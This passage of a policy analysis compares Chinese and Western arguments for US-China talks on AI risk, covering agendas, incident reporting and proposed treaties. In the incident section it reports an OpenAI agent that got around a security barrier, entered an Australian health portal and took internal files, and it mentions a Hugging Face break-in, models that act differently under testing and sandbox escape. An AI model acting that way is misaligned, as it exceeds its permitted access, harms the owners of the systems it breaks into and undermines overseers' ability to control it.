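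The charge is also hard to apply to Bengio, a Canadian academic who sells no models and whose report had Andrew Yao among its senior advisers. The clearest attempt at the summit to exclude China came from US Vice President JD Vance, who said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Guo Jiakun replied for the foreign ministry that China opposed drawing ideological lines and "overstretching the concept of national security", and that it favoured open-source AI, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*.

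A critic could make much the same charge against the defence of openness as against Amodei. Di Dongsheng (翟东升), a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials, has described open-source AI as a strategy for beating the Americans. His *China's AI Strategy* compares it to Mao's plan of surrounding the cities from the countryside. He argues that free Chinese models would win over developers and poorer countries and stop American companies from gaining the monopoly they hope for. He wants the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread the models, even at a loss. He regards superintelligence as a dream that consoles American technology companies.

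An American could quote Di to argue that Chinese talk of openness is a bid for markets, just as Global Times quotes Amodei to argue that American talk of safety is a bid for dominance. Neither quotation settles whether open models are safer. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence. A Chinese model helped investigators there because it lacked safety restrictions, which supports both Fu's and Bengio's positions.

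Fu's call in Munich in February 2026 for cooperation on catastrophic risks was easier to defend, because a catastrophe would not give either country a larger market.

### Chinese scientists raised the danger before the chip controls

Chinese scientists warned about losing control of AI before they had anything to gain by agreeing with Americans, which is the simplest answer to the theory that the risk is an American invention. In 2015, four years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that surpass people. His 2021 paper with six colleagues on the risks of AGI came out a year before the US chip controls. Gao Wen, who would be hard to suspect of trying to slow China down, apparently contributed to it. More recently, Zeng Yi wrote in a research paper sent to CBS News that "the hidden danger of human extinction" was growing by the day.

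The idea of a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, and several of these Chinese scientists signed statements that Westerners helped to write. But they judged the idea for themselves, and they disagreed about timing and remedies, which people repeating foreign talking points would be less likely to do. Their independent judgment answers the claim that the danger is only American propaganda, but leaves open whether the remedies Americans propose would be fair to China.

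### A real danger can have dishonest messengers

Xiao Qian accepts that American executives have commercial reasons for what they say, but she evidently does not think this makes their warnings false. After Amodei's essay, she told Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic, and that he wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his company's advantage. Ten days earlier, she had argued for talks with Washington on the dangers that Amodei describes, and had used an American incident to show how serious they are.

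This is right about evidence that others can check. Hugging Face published its own account of the July break-in, and it is hard to see how exaggerating the intrusion would have helped OpenAI. British testers reported similar behaviour by the Chinese model Kimi K3. An official can accept both findings and still think that Amodei wants to hurt China. Motive matters more when a company describes abilities that only its own staff have tested, because a Chinese scientist cannot check the claim and has good reason to distrust it. Comparing test methods across the two countries would reduce the need for trust, so this suspicion is a reason to hold talks.

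In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, which CISS posted on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao (2026) objects that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates U.S. policy discussion. She concedes that no major power wants to fall behind. But if governments see every advance as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, she writes, cooperation on safety becomes hardest when countries need it most.

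American politicians gave her examples that September. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race to China if it rushed rules into law. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", CBS News reported.

Xiao asks Washington not to view every part of AI governance as containment or ideological competition. Her advice would be just as useful in Beijing, where an editor who reads every American warning as containment also leaves no room for cooperation. She addresses only the Americans, which is easier for a Chinese scholar to publish but less likely to change minds at Global Times. Her advice also doesn't answer an official who regrets the race but thinks China must still run it because the Americans will.

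### Suspicion as a reason to attend

Another argument for talks is that if Washington does use AI rules to hold China back, China has more reason to take part when governments discuss them. Xiao criticises her own government more directly than most proponents do in print. Her September 2026 article faults Beijing for calling for substantive technical exchange without publicly stating an agenda or objectives for the renewed dialogue. The United States has therefore shaped much of the international story and many of the proposed topics.

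The argument suits suspicious officials because it does not depend on their trusting anyone. But it leaves the charge unrebutted, and a hardliner could object that a government that takes part lends its name to the result. If American officials arrived with a finished text, China's presence might make the text look fairer than it was. China Daily's joke about the club implies a sensible condition, that China should help draft the rules before it joins.

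### Keeping the talks away from the rivalry

If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of advanced models while restricting its access to the computing power that runs them, Beijing might ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?", according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. Proponents answer by limiting what the talks cover.

In her November 2025 essay, Xiao asks both countries to name the sensitive areas in which they will not cooperate and then to stop enlarging them. The second request is aimed at the problem Cai identified, that American officials kept adding technologies to the "small yard". Outside the sensitive areas, the two countries could exchange safety principles and good practice. China has also widened its idea of security. In a later article, Xiao recalls that a Chinese national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's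 Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

Cai, who attaches three conditions to any talks, answers Lee's question more exactly in the Guancha.cn interview. She expects no cooperation soon on chips, training data or the core abilities of models. She considers a danger suitable for talks if it crosses borders, neither country can deal with it alone, and the two can discuss it without revealing their most sensitive technology. For instance, they could agree on how to test whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build without showing each other how they trained their models. None of this depends on American chips, so the talks could go on while the chip controls stayed in place. Some Western supporters of talks also want to keep the controls.

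Cai has warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. She told Guancha.cn that Washington could drive Chinese models out of the American market without announcing a ban, by using procurement rules, legal liability and security advisories to make them risky for American firms. In the second week of September, the FBI and two other American agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. The agencies may have had good evidence, but the advisory also fits the mechanism Cai had described a month earlier.

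In her September article, Xiao writes that real progress in official talks needs a minimum of mutual confidence, and that it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3. Xiao also wants both sides to tone down talk of rivalry and to protect researchers, who may fear that joining an honest technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel later.

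Xiao's request is modest, because Washington could still impose restrictions at any other time. But an American official could object that it rewards China for scheduling talks. If the two countries met every month, almost any new restriction would fall just before a round. A short, fixed period without new restrictions before each round would answer this objection, but Xiao does not propose one.

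Neither government has followed Xiao's advice closely, but the talks have continued. The September round took place within days of the advisory on distillation. In November China protested against the new American limits on remote access to chips but still confirmed another round for later that month. China evidently does not require a pause in restrictions before meeting. The restraint Xiao wants might still affect what Chinese delegates are willing to disclose, since a technician has little reason to describe a model's weaknesses to a government looking for grounds to ban it.

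Limiting the scope of the talks answers the containment charge better than any assurance about motives, because Beijing can judge each proposal by what China would have to give up. A shared definition of an AI accident, for example, would burden both countries about equally. Limiting the scope doesn't work for a slowdown, because the two countries are competing over the speed of AI development. Beijing would probably want some assurance that Chinese laboratories could still catch up before it accepted a slowdown, but Amodei called in his essay for the gap to widen.

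## What should the talks cover, and who should write the rules?

Proponents want China to attend while the definitions are still open, so that nobody judges it later by terms it had no part in choosing. If China refused, and American officials and their allies wrote the definition of an "AI incident", they would probably include model theft. Because American agencies already accuse Chinese developers of distillation, China would then appear in the record mostly as the culprit. Chinese officials writing alone could start from their own AI Safety Governance Framework, which counts foreign export controls as a risk to AI, and that would make the United States the culprit.

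Chinese writers call the ability to set such terms "discourse power" (话语权, *huayuquan*). *Quan* can mean a right or a power, so the word covers both having a say and getting others to use one's vocabulary. In December 2015 Xi told a conference on Party schools that countries that fall behind get beaten, poor countries go hungry, and countries that lose their voice get scolded. He said China had largely solved the first two problems but not the third. Chinese officials remember well the precedent of the World Trade Organization, which China joined in 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation, accepting rules that other countries had largely written.

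Some Chinese writers expect AI to spread its makers' rules. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit* summarises a Chinese author's argument that American internet protocols gave the United States "a truly global mechanism of discursive control", and that countries will export standards along with their AI systems. Cai Cuihong's *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* lists standards, narratives and technological resources among the things great powers compete for. She advises China to take part in global governance as well as build up its own technology.

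Proponents admit that this turns the discussion of danger into a contest too. Dong (2025), a researcher at CISS, asks in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* why experts keep agreeing about AI's risks while countries keep competing. Dong suggests that governments and companies each promote the account of risk that suits them, and would rather treat this contest as a way to learn about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle. That is reasonable while the definitions appear only in conference papers, but two governments that want to warn each other about incidents need one definition, or at least two that overlap.

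The argument from rule-making applies equally to the United States. In *Ahead of Beijing*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, Kelly warns fellow Americans that if they stay out, their voices "are absent when the frameworks are being built". The argument gives any country a reason to attend, but it does not show whose rules would be better.

Xiao Qian's complaint that Beijing has published no agenda is about discourse power, though she does not use the term. Events since September have supported her. In November Bessent again described the subjects of the talks, while Chinese officials spoke only in general terms about risk and human control. Silence has some advantages for Beijing, because if it publishes no demands, it cannot publicly fail to obtain them. Xiao evidently thinks the disadvantages are greater. In *US-China AI race must strike a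 balance between security and openness*, she writes that China should help shape a framework for governing AI, not only respond to outside constraints.

### Xiao Qian's plan

Xiao's September article proposes the agenda she finds missing, with three categories of subjects: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks, meaning wider effects on society. She took the categories from the International AI Safety Report by Yoshua Bengio's panel, which is slightly awkward because she worries that others are setting the terms.

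Eleven days later, China's standards committee TC260 published its own scheme, which sorts AI risks into inherent, application and derivative. Bengio's panel treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, while TC260 puts AI that escapes human control among the effects on society, the environment and ethics. Delegates working from different lists could therefore agree that loss of control is urgent but schedule it for different days.

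Xiao thinks misuse is the most promising place to start. She wants the two countries to name categories of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, and to draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable. Chinese officials know negative lists from investment policy, where they name the industries closed to foreigners and leave the rest open. With such a list, the negotiators would not have to agree on which cyber operations are legitimate. Neither government would give up spying on the other, so a list that both could accept would probably cover attacks on hospitals or power stations but not espionage.

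She also wants the two countries' labels for AI-generated content to be compatible, so that a Chinese platform could recognise the label an American model puts on a video. China has required such labels since September 2025, and both countries have an interest in catching fraudsters who imitate the voices of victims' relatives. Her suggestion of coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation would be harder to carry out, because Chinese regulators count political criticism among the dangers to *anquan*, and American officials could not help suppress it without violating their constitution.

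For malfunctions, Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. It would compare how each country evaluates models, what each expects developers to test before release, and how each classifies risks. In May, according to aisafetychina, she had also suggested scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or separately. At a Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said technicians could usefully discuss, for example, how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox, a closed environment for trying out a model, that the model can't escape. Neither discussion would require a country to slow its AI development or open a laboratory to inspectors.

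A standing group would also help with what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand advanced models work mostly in companies and universities, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a national crisis. She wants places, online or in third countries, where experts from both countries can disagree openly without putting themselves or their employers at risk.

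Her last category is systemic risks, which she calls perhaps the least sensitive. China and the United States both worry about children's use of AI, and both expect it to disrupt jobs and schools. Success here might persuade officials that talks are worthwhile. But the subject is easy partly because neither country needs the other to solve it. China can restrict chatbots for children whatever Washington does, so this category fails Cai's test that talks should cover dangers neither country can deal with alone. If the next rounds are as short as the one in Geneva, discussing schools would also leave less time for models that deceive their testers.

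### Longer lists and stricter conditions

Sun Chenghao would have the talks cover much more. In November 2024, he and Zhang wrote in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* that the first round, in Geneva, had run into three difficulties: politics crowded out the technology, arguments over American sanctions obscured the shared risks, and the two sides expected different results. They recommended that officials hold a preliminary meeting, or authorise a Track II meeting, to settle the aims before each round. They also wanted delegates to work through case studies. Delegates working out how to respond to a particular failure would find it harder to turn the discussion to sanctions.

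They translated *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", as two English terms. "Technological safety" covers faults in AI systems, such as unreliable or uncontrollable models, and "application security" covers what people and states do with them. This is neater than most official translations, but the categories overlap. An AI agent that broke into a computer system without being told to would fall under both, since a flaw in the model and a careless user can both contribute to the same break-in.

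By May 2026 Sun's list had grown. He wants the two countries to promote a common way of assessing cross-border risks and sorting them into tiers, one that many other countries could accept. He adds the effects of automation on workers and legal responsibility when AI causes harm. He also wants joint work on global public goods through the United Nations, with pilot projects in disaster management, farming and forecasting epidemics.

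The public goods give the talks something to offer countries that have no advanced AI, and they fill out the "benefits" half of the official agenda. But they could also cause disputes. Sun suggests sharing basic algorithms to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, which an American official who wants to preserve his country's lead would be unlikely to accept. A joint project on flood forecasting could soon raise the question of which chips it may use, returning the delegates to the dispute that stalled the Geneva talks.

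Cai would judge any agenda, whoever wrote it, by three conditions, which aisafetychina set out in May. The first is reciprocity. She is willing to exchange model evaluation methods, safety incident reports, and red-teaming techniques (ways of attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but does not want China "folded passively" into American frameworks. The second is a bounded scope, which would limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, and AI in nuclear command. The third is openness, so that global governance does not become a club of a few technological powers.

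Sun's list fails the second condition because it ranges from epidemics to the question of what makes us human. Cai's conditions are also hard to satisfy together. The more sensitive a subject is, the stronger the case for putting it on a bounded bilateral list, but the less willing two nuclear powers will be to discuss it with other countries. She can satisfy both conditions only if the two countries work out rules first and open them to others afterwards. Countries that join late then face the problem she wants China to avoid.

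In September 2026, Liu Chong of CICIR proposed a structure for the rules, whatever they cover. The two governments would agree on shared terms for AI risks, and then on levels of response that change with the risk, instead of one fixed red line. A fixed line set too low forbids ordinary products, and one set too high delays action until the danger is acute. Under a graded system, a first warning sign might oblige a government only to inform the other, a second might bring technicians together, and only the most serious would require someone to shut a system down.

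Officials could accept the lower levels without giving up much, and they would not need to renegotiate the whole scheme each time models improved. The scheme also resembles China's domestic system, in which TC260 sorts risks into five grades. But at every level, a government can argue that the danger is still one grade lower. The five red lines that Andrew Yao and his colleagues signed in Beijing in 2024 are cruder, but some are much harder to dispute, such as the one against a system copying itself without permission. Either approach would need Liu's first step, the shared terms.

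### AI or "super intelligence"?

The two governments have not agreed on what to call the subject. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account referred to AI throughout. On 29 September Trump signed an order renaming the technology across the US government. China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) reported that he objects to "artificial" because he thinks it suggests something fake, like the media.

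The foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the American claim. On 26 September, a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position on terminology and respected its wording, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cited the state broadcaster China Media Group. The spokesperson added that all parties could continue to discuss the matter and seek consensus, which implies that they had not yet reached one. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi again used the term "artificial intelligence". The next day, Trump told reporters that Xi liked his term. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

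Chinese scholars don't object to the word "superintelligence". In July, two months before the summit, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan published a report on ethics in the age of superintelligence (超级智能时代). But Zeng Yi and most other scientists use the word for a future system that would surpass people in everything, while Trump uses it for any AI from chatbots upwards.

The difference could matter in a written agreement. If a joint text required each country to report "super intelligence incidents", an American official would take this to include an ordinary AI agent that broke into a website. A Chinese regulator could cite the dictionary meaning and reply that no Chinese company has built a superintelligence, so there is nothing to report. China's laws, its technical standards and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative all use the established term, 人工智能, so officials would have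 to decide whether any of them applied.

Beijing's second reason to hesitate is that adopting a rival's name for the whole field would be a clear loss of discourse power. Trump could report Chinese acceptance at home as a success. The safety scientists risk losing most. Zeng argues that nobody should rush to build superintelligence, but in the new American usage that would mean objecting to software that hundreds of millions of people already use.

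Each government can probably keep its own term, as long as the text also describes the systems and events it covers. Xiao's list of what the two sides should report, for example, includes unexpected behaviour by a frontier model and large AI failures in critical infrastructure, and both would mean much the same under either term.

### What the governments have agreed

The two topics the presidents agreed on in September, "risks and benefits" and an incident channel, cover much of what the proponents wanted, but both have little substance so far.

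| Subject | What proponents ask for | What the two governments had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | A technical working group that meets regularly (Xiao) | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices; neither side announced a standing group |
| Incidents | Named contact points and a list of reportable events (Xiao) | A channel in principle, with no published definition or deadline |
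| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Protected infrastructure and negative lists (Xiao) | A shared aim, but no list |
| Social effects and public goods | Dialogue on jobs, and UN pilot projects (Sun) | The word "benefits" |
| Other countries | Openness to the Global South (Cai) | A dialogue between two governments |

Trump, who had resisted regulation, said on 20 November that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

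Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sheehan set a lower bar for the next round, and would be satisfied if the two governments made the talks a regular dialogue and found some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Xiao's plan includes both aims.

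### What an incident notice would need

A recent accident shows how much work the incident channel requires. According to China Central Television, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 when a security barrier stopped it. The agent got around the barrier, entered the health data portal of an Australian government institute, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August, during a review, and emailed the Australians on 10 September. The broadcaster put the delay at almost three months.

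Australia is an American ally, and the incident ended with an apology. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its investigators might have spent the summer studying an intrusion from American servers while nobody in Washington knew about it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

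Each government can share only the incidents it knows about, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. Since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious network incidents within an hour. That rule covers the network where the incident occurs, so it may not apply to a Chinese developer whose agent has broken into someone else's network. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those reports go to the state government, not the federal government.

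Both governments began to look at the gap in October. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that the Chinese leadership called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response but left the details to the ministries. Trump gave his new Super Intelligence Force 120 days to assess the technology's risks, and it will probably review how companies report incidents. It will report early in 2027, and the trade truce that protects the talks may have lapsed by then. Even a strict reporting duty would not have helped the Australians before August, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Developers would also have to monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents.

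The second requirement is a threshold for giving notice, and the experts disagree about where to set it. Triolo would expect a notice whenever an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

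A low threshold would produce so many notices that officials would soon stop reading them. If the threshold were high, a government might not learn of an incident until an agent had done great damage. Liu's graded responses could help. Technicians would get a routine message about any unauthorised entry into a government network, while duty officers would be told at once about harm to a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks the two leaders should quickly be told of an incident involving nuclear command.

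Xiao proposes emergency contact points to receive such messages, and would let them develop into a more formal crisis channel as the two sides gained confidence. She does not say which agencies should provide them, which is the difficult part. The China AI Safety and Development Association has the technical contacts but no clear authority. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes, or at new regulators, could staff the contact points.

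It is unclear whether the hotline is staffed yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in the Chinese broadcast of 5 October that, as far as he knew, the channel had already started to operate. He is well placed to know, since the Asia Society takes part in the Track 1.5 dialogue. But six weeks later, before the Shenzhen summit, reporters still described the hotline as an idea that the presidents would try to advance. Rudd may have been referring to the diplomats who would set it up.

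The last problem is that an honest notice gives away some secrets. Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited information, including incidents that are already public, and share more over time. The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia would make good first cases because both are already known.

Companies also have secrets to protect from the other country's government. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably fear that reporting a dangerous failure would help Bessent, who leads the American side, decide which companies to sanction. International aviation rules address a similar problem by requiring accident investigators to look for causes without assigning blame. China and the United States could promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or prosecution. This would extend to companies the protection that Xiao wants for individual researchers.

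### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been building its own venue while the bilateral channel takes shape. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China has since launched it in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to help countries, especially developing ones, share in AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at the July 2026 Shanghai conference. Those countries have not necessarily joined WAICO, so the figure is only a rough guide to its support.

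The proponents connect WAICO only loosely with the talks. Xue Lan presents WAICO as a complement to the United Nations. Sun's plan would spread agreed principles through the UN and leaves WAICO out. Xiao mentions WAICO in the same article as the talks, but as a difficulty. She reports that some people in Washington see it as China's response to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips and other AI supplies, and this has added to the impression that the two countries are building rival institutions.

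WAICO could still serve the talks. If Beijing and Washington agreed on what counts as an AI incident, the organisation could take the definition to countries that have no testing institutes, which would partly meet Cai's demand for openness. China could instead settle a definition with its partners in Shanghai first, then present it to the Americans as the view of some thirty countries. This would give Beijing the discourse power it wants, but it would probably lead Washington to do the same with Pax Silica. An Ethiopian hospital that ran a Chinese model on an American company's servers might then have to report the same failure under two definitions.

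## How do Chinese and Western arguments for AI risk talks differ?

Western supporters of AI risk talks with China, most of them American, must also persuade sceptics at home. Opponents in Beijing fear that Washington will use talks to hold China back, while opponents in Washington fear that Beijing will use them to win concessions, time or secrets. Supporters in each capital respond to their own opponents, so the two groups can sound further apart than they are. They also sometimes back the same measure for reasons that would alarm the other country.

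### What Western supporters propose

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the most modest proposal. Mark MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander is a former American diplomat who has also worked for the Chinese company Tencent. They want government specialists from both countries to meet often and compare how they test models and how they reduce three risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and faulty software that could wreck critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt a safety measure only because it found the measure useful, not as part of a bargain. Their model is the 2024 understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons. In their view, both leaders already wanted this, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

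MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls, Chinese access to the best American models, and limits on Chinese open-source models off the agenda for the talks. Access is contentious. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools, but it included no Chinese organisation, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. MacCarthy and Schonander grant that access might help Chinese defenders, but they accept Paul Triolo's judgement that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

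Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. In the AI dialogue, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

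In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler consider military AI the most tractable subject for talks. Both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas they compete over commercial AI and disagree about surveillance. Stokes and Remler want experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and then to discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen if the two countries' autonomous ships collide. They also present talks as a display of American strength. Diplomats could tell Beijing how the United States would respond to particular acts, and if China walked out, Washington would look like the responsible party.

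Some former US officials support talks because Americans could learn about China's AI. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talks give Americans "visibility" into China's successes and failures in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether they want to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument would give Chinese officials good reason to keep their engineers out of the talks.

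The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, advised American officials to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, let the Chinese ask questions, and then ask directly whether China would consider ways of pacing AI development. The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It thinks Americans should publish even if the Chinese do not, because a developer that kept a better safety method to itself would only make a rival more likely to build something uncontrollable.

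Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence until scientists could build it safely, which might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty took effect, better methods would let developers train more capable models within the limit. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onwards, and nobody could gather more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

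### Six points of comparison

| Question | Chinese proponents | Western supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger comes first? | Misuse, as the easiest start (Xiao); loss of control (Zeng) | Misuse and unreliable models (MacCarthy and Schonander); military accidents (CNAS); loss of control (Scher and colleagues) |
| Who caused the mistrust? | Mostly Washington, though Xiao faults both | Mostly Beijing, though some blame American policy |
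| Must trust or verification come first? | A minimum of political confidence (Xiao) | Neither, for an exchange of methods; verification, for a halt (Scher and colleagues) |
| Are chip controls part of the subject? | No, but Washington should not add new ones just before a round (Xiao) | No, and Washington may tighten them at any time; yes, in a treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
| Is slowing down an option? | Yes for Zeng; no for Gao Wen and Gong Ke | Yes for Center for American Progress and Scher and colleagues; not a subject for MacCarthy and Schonander |
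| May two countries decide for the rest? | They may begin, if others can join (Sun, Cai) | They may lead, and press others to follow (Scher and colleagues) |

Both camps put misuse by terrorists and criminals near the top, largely because officials can discuss it without accusing each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed in May that the two governments begin with how to test models for extreme risks. A small poll by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, also favored similar subjects. He asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve subjects for importance and chance of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk rated highest on both. Kimmel found the respondents through his own contacts and referrals, so the poll is weak evidence of wider opinion, but its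 ranking is close to Xiao's.

Chinese and Western arguments differ over whose AI is likely to do the harm. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls China's open-source models riskier than American ones and cites a test in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably. The Center for American Progress suspects that Party leaders are confident in their control of Chinese laboratories and mainly fear that an American company will rush out a model to please investors. This is a guess, but it fits the Chinese state security minister's alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If each government fears the other's laboratories most, both have a reason to join talks, but each will want to begin with the other's models.

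Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster asked Washington to separate real security threats from technological competition, and to investigate and audit American companies before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second demand, since American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because a suspicious Chinese official would be unlikely to accept a future audit requirement in one state as proof that the rules already bind American companies.

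The two sides disagree over blame because they remember different events. Xiao describes "reciprocal actions", including American restrictions on Chinese robots and a Chinese warning about Anthropic's Claude, and sees contradictory policies in both governments. Most of the American authors point to promises China did not keep. CNAS cites the 2015 agreement against stealing commercial secrets by hacking. Kimmel gives a fairer explanation of its failure, which is that the agreement banned theft intended to help companies compete, and neither government would let the other judge its intent.

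Alvin Wang Graylin, a US-based technology executive now at the Asia Society, makes arguments much closer to Beijing's. He worked in China for most of the past two decades. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the fear that China will win if America slows down "complete BS" and says American restrictions taught Chinese companies "how to climb better". He recalls that after new sanctions, officials called his friends in the Chinese chip industry to offer money and customers. His evidence is anecdotal, but his views show that a speaker's nationality does not determine whom he blames.

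### Trust, chips and speed

MacCarthy and Schonander expect trust to grow out of technical meetings, and would discuss red lines only once some trust exists. Xiao thinks meaningful progress needs some political confidence at the start. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest is enough if both governments understand how bad a loss of control would be. Scher and colleagues assume there will be no trust, so their proposed treaty relies on inspections and each government's own spying.

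Inspection is harder for the weaker side to accept. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) cites Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua, who thinks Beijing puts building its nuclear retaliatory force, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassuring Washington. Kimmel sees a parallel in AI, where China may prefer to catch up before it negotiates limits. On verification, however, Chinese scientists are closer to MIRI than to Chinese strategists. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan all signed the Venice statement, which asked for research on it.

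Chinese and Western writers seem to agree that chip controls should stay out of the talks, but they mean different things by this. Chris McGuire wants tighter controls and safety talks at the same time, and MacCarthy and Schonander see no contradiction in that. Xiao thinks keeping the subjects apart includes some restraint on controls, at least in the days before a meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander do offer China one valuable assurance by insisting that Washington should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to push China away from open source, because Beijing would see this as disguised containment.

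Both Americans and Chinese disagree among themselves about whether to slow AI development. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and the Chinese government rejects a slowdown partly because it suspects American motives. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent's reason would no longer apply if China agreed to cooperate, though it admits that he might not change his position.

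The MIRI treaty would test both governments' motives. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks, so American opponents could say it favors China. But the treaty would let people keep using existing AI, and the best existing models are American. Laboratories in both countries have already exceeded its limit on training, so Chinese companies could not legally catch up through bigger training runs, and the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. A Chinese opponent could therefore argue that it would keep China in second place.

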